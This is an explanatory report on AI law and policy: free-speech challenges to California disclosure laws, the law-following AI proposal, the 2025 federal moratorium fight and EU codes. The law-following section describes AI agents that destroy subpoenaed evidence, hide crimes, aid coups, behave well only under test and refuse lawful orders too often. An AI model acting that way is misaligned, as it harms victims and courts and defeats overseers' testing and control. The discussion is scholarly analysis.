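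On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and thought the law was probably valid, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains. The law firm Jones Walker points out that he ruled only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. According to LawAI, he also wrote that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

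xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to the result, and even a clear win for California would leave open how the *Zauderer* test applies to statements about future catastrophes. xAI has also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes.

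### Four safety rules under the tests

To reduce catastrophic risk, a state might require a license before release, ban publishing the weights of dangerous models, require developers to publish a safety framework, or require confidential incident reports. No court has ruled on any of these measures for frontier AI, so the following table is a prediction.

| Rule | Main point in dispute | Test if the developer wins that point | Test if the state wins it |
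|---|---|---|---|
| License before release | Are the model's outputs protected speech? | Strict scrutiny and a presumption against prior restraint | Intermediate scrutiny or less |
| Ban on publishing weights | Are the weights expression? | Probably intermediate scrutiny | Basic reasonableness, unless users lose access |
| Published safety framework | Are the statements factual and uncontroversial? | Strict scrutiny | *Zauderer* |
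| Confidential incident reports | Does a report to officials compel speech in the relevant sense? | Unsettled | Basic reasonableness |

Licensing is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A rule that requires official permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The trial court in *Bernstein* struck down the encryption rules on this ground. If outputs are protected speech, an agency that denies a model a license after reading its answers looks very much like a censor.

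If outputs are not protected speech, the license would probably survive. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 compares a law that stops an unsafe release to a ban on fires during a drought, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The bill would have let developers certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or, failing that, take precautions against their misuse. The article argues that this would pass intermediate scrutiny unless officials rejected every certificate without reading it or set standards that nobody could meet. Legislators could protect a licensing law, whether or not outputs are protected speech, by giving the agency a short deadline, publishing precise criteria and letting developers appeal to a judge.

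A ban on publishing weights is safer from a First Amendment challenge. Even a judge who thought weights were expressive could follow *Corley* and treat the ban as aimed at what the file does. A ban on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would not depend on content, but it would also block harmless models and may restrict more than necessary. Limiting the ban to models that give dangerous answers would make it narrower but more dependent on what the models say. Legislators could combine the two by applying a safety test to models above a compute threshold, though a developer would probably challenge the test.

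A requirement to publish a framework is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a licensing requirement, but it may well reach a court sooner because SB 53 already imposes it. A developer would cite *X Corp.* and argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion on how an AI might escape human control. California could answer that the framework describes the company's own procedures. The statute defines catastrophic risk largely by deaths and property damage, which are less open to political dispute than "hate speech", and it lets each company choose its own safety standards. A law requiring a company to state the probability that its model would cause a catastrophe would be much more vulnerable.

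Confidential incident reports are the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A developer that privately tells officials about an accident doesn't have to repeat the state's message to its customers, and the government has long required similar reports about workplaces, aircraft and medicines. In *X Corp.*, by contrast, the state planned to publish the companies' reports. Confidentiality isn't a complete defense, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors. The Court was concerned that fear of exposure might discourage people from supporting a cause. That concern hardly applies when a company reports that its model broke out of a test environment.

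The rules that would do the most for safety tend to be the hardest to defend in court. Licensing can stop a dangerous release, but it is more legally vulnerable than incident reporting, which happens only after something has gone wrong. Legislators who want to avoid litigation therefore have reason to prefer disclosure rules, and a ruling on outputs that is favorable to regulators would most help those who want to go beyond disclosure.

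### Anthropic's own speech

No one disputes that the First Amendment protects a developer's statements about AI policy. In 2026, two courts had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for such statements. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and had said so publicly. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the designations kept the company's models out of defense contracts.

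In August, a federal judge in California held that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it had rejected a contract term, not because of its advocacy. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

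These rulings concern the government as a customer, so they offer little guidance on whether a state may license models or restrict their output. They matter more for disclosure requirements, because a company that has to publish its safety policies gives officials written positions to object to. The company will be more candid if it can rely on courts to stop retaliation.

### Whether positions follow funding

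Salib has the closest links to longtermist donors. His article identifies him as law and policy advisor at the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has supported, and thanks Christoph Winter and Ketan Ramakrishnan for comments. He was later a visiting senior fellow at LawAI. Rozenshtein's article lists his posts at the University of Minnesota, Lawfare and the Brookings Institution. In March 2026, two years after his article on weights, LawAI published a paper he co-wrote, but this does not show that it paid for either piece. Sokhansanj wrote his commentary for LawAI.

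On the other side, Volokh taught at UCLA and was about to join the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, when he recorded *AI And Free Speech* with Bambauer. Barthold wrote for TechFreedom. Some people who favor broad protection may still have received longtermist money, because university and think-tank posts do not rule out outside grants.

The authors with known links to longtermist-funded bodies all want to leave room for safety laws. So does Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a group that Tallinn and Moskovitz have backed. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the xAI appeal supports California, and 28 scholars and civil-society groups joined it.

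Funding does not explain the whole division. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the Character.AI case, also wants courts to distinguish a chatbot's words from protected speech, and her concern is harm to individual users. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief arguing that xAI had not shown that AB 2013 was unconstitutional. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, although his argument would make it easier to restrict them. Donors may also have chosen scholars who already held these views.

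The order of Salib's argument is a better reason to be cautious about it than his funding is. He first describes the safety laws he thinks are necessary, then looks for a reading of the First Amendment that permits them. Judges will have to apply whatever rule they adopt to laws on political bias and offensive jokes as well as nerve agents, and few of those cases will involve a catastrophe.

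## Law-following AI

Liability rules, compute thresholds and disclosure laws apply to people and companies. LawAI's researchers have also asked whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, should have legal duties of their own. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that they should, and that the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to break it, at least where the stakes are high. They have in mind agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such agents did not exist when the Fordham Law Review published the article.

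### An order to destroy evidence

Suppose a court subpoenas a company's emails about a dangerous product. A manager tells an employee to delete the most damaging ones, which would be a crime. The employee might obey, but might also refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, or report the manager to prosecutors in return for leniency.

An AI agent cannot go to prison, and one that is loyal only to its user may delete the emails. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman", because it treats the law only as a risk to its user. Suppose the emails would cost the company $50 million in the lawsuit and the penalty for deleting them is $200 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the henchman deletes the emails. If it is 30%, the expected penalty is $60 million, and the henchman keeps them. A law-following agent would refuse to delete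 them in either case.

AI henchmen could be better at crime than people. They would have no reason to make a deal with prosecutors, and their users could erase their memories. They might also hide a crime from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. A careful manager would just tell the agent to make sure the lawsuit went well, without mentioning the emails. The proposal therefore covers both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones.

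O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect the market to solve this problem. Most people would not want an agent that seriously harmed others for their benefit, but many might not mind one that broke the law in minor ways, and developers would have a reason to sell it to them. Developers also do not yet know how to make an agent reliably do what its user intends, so even an honest manager's agent might delete the emails.

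### Why government comes first

The proposal gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. For example, it treats avoiding murder as much more important than avoiding jaywalking. It does not require agents to obey every law, and it would let them take some legal risks.

Proponents of law-following AI think the case for it is strongest for agents that exercise government power. Suppose Congress subpoenas an agency's records and the head of the agency wants to destroy them. A human official who helped could face prosecution, and some officials would refuse even without that threat. An AI agent without legal constraints would consider only the possible consequences for the agency head, who may have partial immunity.

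In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff did not know that the note was false, and some states are immune from suit.

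Human disobedience also protects against coups, because a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove this protection.

A simpler solution would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when this would be right, but they worry about missing out on cheaper and better public services. They add that officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and that foreign rivals may adopt agents anyway. These are good reasons to use agents for some government work, but they do not show that an agent should run a prison.

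In the Lawfare essay *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them official power. They and their co-authors are less certain about requiring this of private companies, because a licensing system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule might require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Courts could also let people cancel contracts they were tricked into signing by an AI agent willing to break the law for its user.

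### Whether an AI agent can break the law

One problem for the proposal is that, strictly speaking, there is not yet any law for an AI agent to follow. The ban on destroying evidence applies to persons, and an AI agent is not legally a person. If the agent deletes the emails, the manager may have committed a crime, but the agent has not.

One solution is to pass laws that impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, which would make them what O'Keefe and colleagues call "legal actors". The law already protects young children and future generations while asking little or nothing of them, but duties without rights are much rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model, and that people may eventually want to give rights to agents that play a large part in society. But they argue that an entity able to reason about the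 law and adjust its behavior can reasonably have a duty to do so. If a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, the law could sensibly require it to.

Legal duties for agents would also help victims recover damages from companies. An employer generally has to pay for torts its employees commit at work, so a company that replaces an employee with an agent might escape this liability if an agent can't commit a tort. Some critics fear that blaming agents would let humans avoid responsibility. The article answers that developers and users would have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law.

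*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, in which agents are designed to obey the rules that would apply if they were human. The agent would refuse to delete the emails because an employee who deleted them would be breaking the law. California's SB 53 already uses a similar comparison in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes certain conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

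A developer can adopt this second approach without waiting for a legislature. But an agent that deleted the emails would then have broken no law, only a policy that the developer could change. Someone also has to decide which human to compare the agent with, since a records clerk, a lawyer and a police officer have different duties. Legislators could settle this by writing duties for agents in particular jobs. Developers could use the human comparison now while legislators turn the most important duties into law.

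Either way, many crimes depend on the offender's state of mind. Companies delete emails every day, and doing so becomes a crime when the purpose is to keep them from a court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to judge an agent's purpose:

- The circumstances. If the agent had read the subpoena, a court could treat it as knowing about it. The manager's instructions would be evidence of its purpose.
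- The agent's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before acting, and the text might mention keeping the emails from the court. It does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, though.
- The model's internal workings. Researchers hope to learn to identify a model's goals from its internal calculations.
- A separate criminal code. Legislators could define offenses for AI agents that leave out the state of mind.

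A flat ban on deleting subpoenaed emails would cover an agent that could not have known about the subpoena, so a cautious agent might stop deleting anything. The article offers a better version, which an agent violates only if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. An agent that had read the subpoena and was ordered to delete the most damaging emails would clearly violate it.

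### Legal alignment and treaties

Most AI developers now write their own rules for how their models should behave. Google, for example, tuned Gemini to show a variety of people, then apologized in 2024 after it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues think laws passed by an elected legislature are a more legitimate source of limits on what users can do. People who disagree about choices like Google's may still agree that an AI agent should not destroy evidence. Law also has recognized sources and courts to settle disputes, which ethics lacks.

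Kolt and 16 co-authors, including O'Keefe, place this idea in a broader field they call legal alignment. Besides giving AI systems laws to obey, they want to borrow methods of legal interpretation, which could help an agent decide, for example, whether a subpoena for "communications" covered transcripts of voice messages. They also want to borrow legal structures. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent sometimes has to ask for clarification, so an AI agent told to "tidy up" the archive could ask whether that included the subpoenaed emails. They regard obedience to law as a minimum that other safety methods would supplement.

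Treaty-following AI would apply the same design to agreements between states. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors see the records of large AI training runs, and an official orders an agent to erase them. An agent designed to follow the treaty would refuse, making it harder for the government to cheat. O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following agents could make treaties cheaper to enforce. But the government might be able to retrain or replace its agents, and other countries would need a way to check that it had not. There may also be no court with the power to settle what the treaty means.

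*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises further problems with agents much more capable than humans. Current training methods may not work on these agents, and laws written for humans may not suit them. The agents may also help to make and enforce the law, and one that drafts the rules of evidence could weaken the rule that stops it from deleting emails. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) ask which legal functions should never be automated, and suggest that only humans should sit on the highest court.

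### How well current models do

An agent has to recognize an illegal order before it can refuse it, and models have become much better at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

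A model that understands the law may still break it. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instructed them in 2025 to comply with applicable laws. The company's tests of GPT-4.5 that year give a rough idea of how well such instructions work. Depending on the test, the model refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the company's content rules and answered 71% to 85% of requests that did not.

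Suppose an agent with the same error rates received 1,000 orders, ten of them illegal. It would carry out at most one or two of the illegal orders, but would refuse between about 150 and 290 of the lawful ones. The real number of mistaken refusals would probably be lower, because these tests often include harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4.5 is also an old model, and the tests were about forbidden content, not about whether an agent with access to a company's files would obey an order to destroy evidence.

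The Hugging Face breach is more like the email example. A rule that covered only illegal orders would not have applied, because nobody directly told OpenAI's agents to break in.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that tests can establish whether an agent follows the law. Research on agents that misbehave suggests that an agent might only appear to obey, for example by protecting emails during a test and deleting them once nobody is watching. This is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on testing agents before governments use them. Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems can already recognize when someone is testing them.

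### Objections

Laws are often vague, so an agent that follows them needs a way to interpret them. If each agent relied on its own reading, a model with unusual interpretations of the law could act on them in thousands of companies at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more attractive for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence, even though either could change the result. Similarly, when state law is unclear, federal judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule without considering whether its judges take bribes.

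This method works less well for government, where the proposal matters most, because many rules that bind officials never come before a court. An agent could consult a human lawyer in difficult cases. That is easy with the emails, which the agent can safely keep while it waits, but harder for a military agent that has to respond to an attack.

Laws can also conflict. A European customer may have the right to make a company delete personal data that an American court has ordered it to keep. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an agent might follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user is. They suggest starting from the existing rules for legal disputes that cross borders, but leave open who should choose which law the agent follows.

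A critic raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, the opening post of the series in which O'Keefe first proposed the idea. The critic argued that if a law was obviously good, an AI system that followed human preferences would obey it anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. The email example supports this reply, because the manager's preferences conflict with the court's and the agent works for the manager.

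Unjust laws are harder to deal with. Suppose the subpoena orders a journalist to reveal a source. Some journalists would go to jail rather than comply, but a law-following agent would not help them destroy their notes. The article's argument from legitimacy is also much weaker in a dictatorship. Under the article's proposal, agents could also reason about morality, so an agent could refuse an order that was lawful but cruel. It still could not break an unjust law for a good reason unless legislators had left that law off the list. A government that passes unjust laws is unlikely to exempt agents from them.

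Even good laws can become oppressive if agents obey them perfectly. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement of traffic laws they support. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that legislators never expected officials to apply strictly. These are good reasons to begin with serious crimes and constitutional violations. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn to refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crime, and that this could itself break discrimination law.

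Holding people liable might make the proposal unnecessary. A company that must pay for its agent's crimes has a reason to choose an agent that does not commit them, although in the earlier example a 5% chance of a $200 million penalty was not enough. Some workshop participants thought rules based on employers' and corporations' liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this because insurers would often pay the damages, and insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies more secure. But few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. The case for law-following agents in government is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring them in private companies.

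### How LawAI built the field

Law-following AI might not have received much attention without longtermist funding, whereas courts would have had to deal with AI liability and free speech anyway. O'Keefe set out the idea in 2022 in *Law-Following AI*, a series of posts he wrote in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI. He presented it as a way to improve the long-term future of AI. The 2025 article instead emphasizes life, liberty and the rule of law, and does not rely on the claim that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

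The idea has older roots. Leon Wein wrote about the legal responsibility of intelligent machines in 1992, and in 2011 Samir Chopra and Laurence White discussed giving artificial agents a strong motivation to obey the law. But much earlier scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate a few specific rules into code. Language models can read laws as written, which makes it more realistic to ask an agent to follow a large body of law.

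LawAI set a research agenda for law-following AI and made AI agents and the rule of law one of the two main subjects of its Legal Frontiers team. In August 2025 it brought more than 40 scholars to Cambridge for the first workshop on the subject, with support from a university research center and a British government research agency. Most of O'Keefe's co-authors on the legal alignment paper work at universities. Their interest is some evidence that LawAI has changed what other scholars study, although Kolt and others were already writing about the law of AI agents before the workshop.

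## Advising on federal pre-emption and the EU Code of Practice

Law-following AI is a design for agents that mostly do not exist yet. In 2025 LawAI's lawyers also worked on two texts that politicians and officials were still writing: a plan in the US Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

### A moratorium in a budget bill

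In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215–214 for a tax and spending bill that would also have barred states and local governments from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, CIO Dive reports. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, called this pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law) unprecedented because Congress was offering no substantial federal policy to replace the state laws. The closest examples he could find were much narrower, such as a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes.

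Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise block them by refusing to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule limits what it can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Congressional Research Service lists these among several tests. If the presiding officer agrees, it takes 60 votes to save the provision. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority removes whatever she rules out.

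According to the Senate Budget Committee, a provision with no budgetary effect can still survive if it is a "term and condition" of federal spending. Weil thought the House version did not qualify for this exception. The bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to update its own computer systems, which hardly required suspending state AI laws across the country. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a higher minimum wage in a reconciliation bill, although it would have affected federal spending much more directly.

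Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposal. States would have to suspend their AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. The program already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains the change as an attempt to avoid the problem with the House version. Conditions on spending usually pass the Byrd Rule, according to the R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test*. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the new version on June 21.

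### LawAI's two objections

Cruz said the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). But *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for LawAI, concluded that a state could lose its share of the whole $42.45 billion. One subsection limited the conditions to new money, but another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium, without saying which funds.

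Utah, for example, had an existing allocation of $317 million. If Commerce had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received less than $4 million more. By accepting it, the state would have risked losing all $317 million if it later enforced an AI law, even by mistake.

The second objection was that an AI company might have been able to ask a federal judge to block a state law, even if the Commerce Department was willing to let the state keep its money. Under the text, no participating state "may enforce" AI regulations, and the text did not make the loss of funding the only penalty. Courts had read similar words in the 1978 airline law as allowing companies to sue.

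Arnold and Bullock (2025) turned both points into procedural objections in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a company's right to sue that state is much harder to describe as one because the company is not a party to the grant. The clawback had a similar weakness, since almost 99% of the money at stake was not in the bill.

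These were good arguments for narrowing the moratorium, but they could not have defeated it. Arnold and Bullock said so and explained how to fix each problem. Cruz could have added a sentence making the loss of new BEAD money the only penalty, and the moratorium would have remained.

### The parliamentarian and the vote

MacDonough reopened her review within days. She met Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on June 25, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that Cruz had to rewrite the provision, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced her decision. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports that the moratorium could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million.

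The revised text protected states that refused the new money. In a follow-up, *The AI moratorium*, LawAI argued that states that accepted the money could still lose all their BEAD funding. Wealthy states could easily decline it. In *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) put California's BEAD award at $1.9 billion, against an annual state budget of about $327 billion. The moratorium would therefore have been weakest against California, whose AI laws its supporters most wanted to stop.

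If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them. Ron Johnson and Josh Hawley already opposed it, and Susan Collins later co-sponsored the amendment against it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also criticized it, but she agreed with Cruz on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses.

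On the night of June 29, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published another commentary, also called *The AI Moratorium*, which warned that the exemptions would probably fail. The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from imitation, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court might well have found its burden disproportionate. Blackburn backed out of the deal. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and Cruz voted with the majority.

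### How much was LawAI's doing

LawAI reports that it became a "go-to advisor" on the moratorium, briefed congressional staff and wrote memos that circulated widely, but it does not claim to have defeated the proposal.

Other people certainly used its analysis. Cochrane and Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation quoted the institute by name in the Daily Signal on June 26. The vote depended on Republicans, who were more likely to listen to Heritage than to a small institute from Cambridge. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a journalist's account of the dispute, reproduced LawAI's summary of the Blackburn compromise.

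It is harder to show that LawAI changed the parliamentarian's mind. Arnold and Bullock drafted their Byrd Rule memo on June 26, the day after her meeting with the two senators, and noted that she might already have found the first problem. LawAI's earlier commentary could have reached her through Senate staff, but others were making the same complaint. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, the Center for American Progress announced its own analysis of the $42.45 billion.

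Cantwell made the same complaint in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, an undated memo that does not mention LawAI. She also thought the bill would freeze money that states had received but not yet passed on to broadband companies, whereas Bullock and Arnold read the same subsection as covering only new money. Her staff had therefore probably worked out at least part of the argument themselves.

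LawAI has a better claim to have influenced the end of the Blackburn compromise, because its warning came out before Blackburn withdrew and concerned the laws she cared about most. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that advocacy groups seized on what they called a loophole that would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. It does not say where the groups got the point, and a competent lawyer could have found the loophole quickly. Axios credits a coalition that included governors, attorneys general, unions, religious organizations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups, and never names LawAI. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, and Republican senators would have listened to them without any help from LawAI.

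### The executive order

The administration then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the federal government has to rely on an existing federal law or persuade a court that the state has violated the Constitution. The administration therefore planned to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws and to use broadband money as leverage again.

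When a draft leaked in November 2025, LawAI published a commentary doubting the task force's legal grounds and objecting to the plan to restrict or withhold federal grants. Congress had just declined to attach this kind of condition to BEAD in the moratorium dispute, and an agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose new conditions on money Congress has appropriated.

President Trump signed the order in December. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD allocation they did not need to build networks. By one estimate, these funds totaled more than $22 billion, over 40 times the new money in the Senate bill.

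Charlie Bullock of LawAI had discussed the order's possible chilling effect on state legislation with The Verge, a technology news site. Some evidence from Missouri supports his concern. In April 2026, several lawmakers there were reluctant to advance an AI bill because they feared losing access to $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The condition may be unlawful, but legislators who can't risk losing the money still have a reason to drop the bill.

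### One national rule or gradual pre-emption

In an article for Lawfare, Bullock proposed that Congress pre-empt narrow categories of state law, one at a time, and adopt substantive federal AI policy in exchange. For example, Congress could require every large developer to publish a safety framework and then pre-empt only the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that impose the same requirement. State laws on chatbots for children or deepfakes would stay in force until Congress was ready to address those subjects.

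This approach limits the damage if Congress makes a mistake. It also suits the Senate's rules. The Center for American Progress expects a new attempt to block state laws would probably fall outside reconciliation and need 60 votes, so Republicans would have to offer a federal law that some Democrats wanted.

Supporters of a single national rule think companies need it soon. After the Senate vote, Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said that startups would face a chaotic patchwork of state laws. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which Meta backs, warned that China would benefit. Both speak for interested parties, but a company with ten employees that sells one product in 50 states may indeed have to pay a lawyer to read 50 sets of rules, while Meta already employs such lawyers.

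Uniform rules also have an advantage for frontier models, because a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, noted in 2025 that legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, some of which dealt with fundamental questions of national security. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* reports that he thought a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI would be "really damaging".

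Rossen also said that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because the states used similar concepts. New York has since done something similar for frontier AI by amending the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The case for national uniformity is strong where states impose conflicting duties, but it is a weaker argument for the 2025 moratorium, which would have produced uniformity mainly by leaving most of the subject unregulated.

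States were still making AI law in late 2026, and the RAISE Act was about to take effect. In October, LawAI published recommendations for amending California's incident-reporting rules and a commentary urging Massachusetts to lead on AI's biggest risks. Both were useful only if federal law had not already displaced state regulation of frontier AI.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU had already passed its AI Act, but the Act gives few details about the duties it imposes on developers of models with systemic risk, normally those above the 10^25 threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to supply those details.

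The code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign it must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance another way. Winter calls the code a "comprehensive legal framework" in his introduction to LawAI's report, but a later page describes it more accurately as voluntary guidance.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to write a framework for managing dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of human control. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they report to the European AI Office on each model they release. SB 53 also requires a framework but relies more on publication, while the European documents mainly go to a regulator that can ask questions about them.

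OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. xAI's choice suggests that this chapter was not the most controversial part for every company, but also that the chapter's requirements were close to what developers were already prepared to do.

### LawAI's work with the AI Office

According to LawAI, Winter advised the AI Office on legal questions during the drafting of the safety and security chapter. This may have been a more direct form of influence than anything the institute did in Washington, because an adviser can change a sentence before anyone outside sees it. It is also much harder to trace, because LawAI does not identify any provision that Winter proposed or altered. Independent experts led the drafting and received comments from about 1,000 participants, so even a provision that matched LawAI's published views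 could have come from someone else.

His testimony to the European Parliament in July 2025 is easier to check, because Parliament broadcasts such meetings. He recommended that the EU give the AI Office more resources and require AI agents to follow the law. To illustrate the office's lack of resources, he pointed to reports that Meta had offered one researcher €190 million, which was more than the office's budget.

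LawAI trained several people whom the office later hired. Four former research scholars had joined or accepted offers, and a former summer fellow was due to start in 2026. These appointments show that the office valued their expertise, but they don't show that the recruits interpret the Act as LawAI would.

The institute is also writing the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*. A legal commentary explains a statute provision by provision, and European lawyers often consult one before they look for cases. LawAI began work in the second half of 2025 with its own editors and about a dozen outside contributors, and started publishing in early 2026. The commentary covers the duties for general-purpose models and how officials enforce them, but not the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses.

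The commentary could become influential simply because it is early. The Act has 113 articles and 180 explanatory recitals, and courts have had little chance to interpret the parts on general-purpose models. A company lawyer or an official who needs to know what counts as a "serious incident" may start from the commentary's answer. The University of Cambridge is LawAI's partner in the project, but Winter teaches there, so its involvement is not an independent endorsement. Citations by regulators, courts or lawyers unconnected to the institute would be much better evidence of influence.

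The American work is easier to assess because the bill's drafts and LawAI's commentaries are public. LawAI also sent comments to the California experts and says it was satisfied with their final report, but they might have reached the same conclusions without reading the comments.

### Radical optionality

In one sentence of its work on the moratorium, LawAI warned that a state might accept the broadband money before knowing how valuable the power to regulate AI would be. If new dangers then emerged as AI improved, the state would be unable to regulate without losing its BEAD funds. This warning anticipated LawAI's program for the following year.

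LawAI set out its answer, which it calls "radical optionality", in an April 2026 essay. Governments that regulate AI too early may suppress useful technology, but if they wait too long, they may lose control of it. LawAI wants them to use the time in between to acquire the information, staff and legal powers they would need to act quickly. The idea resembles a financial option, where a buyer pays a small sum now for the right to make a larger purchase later.

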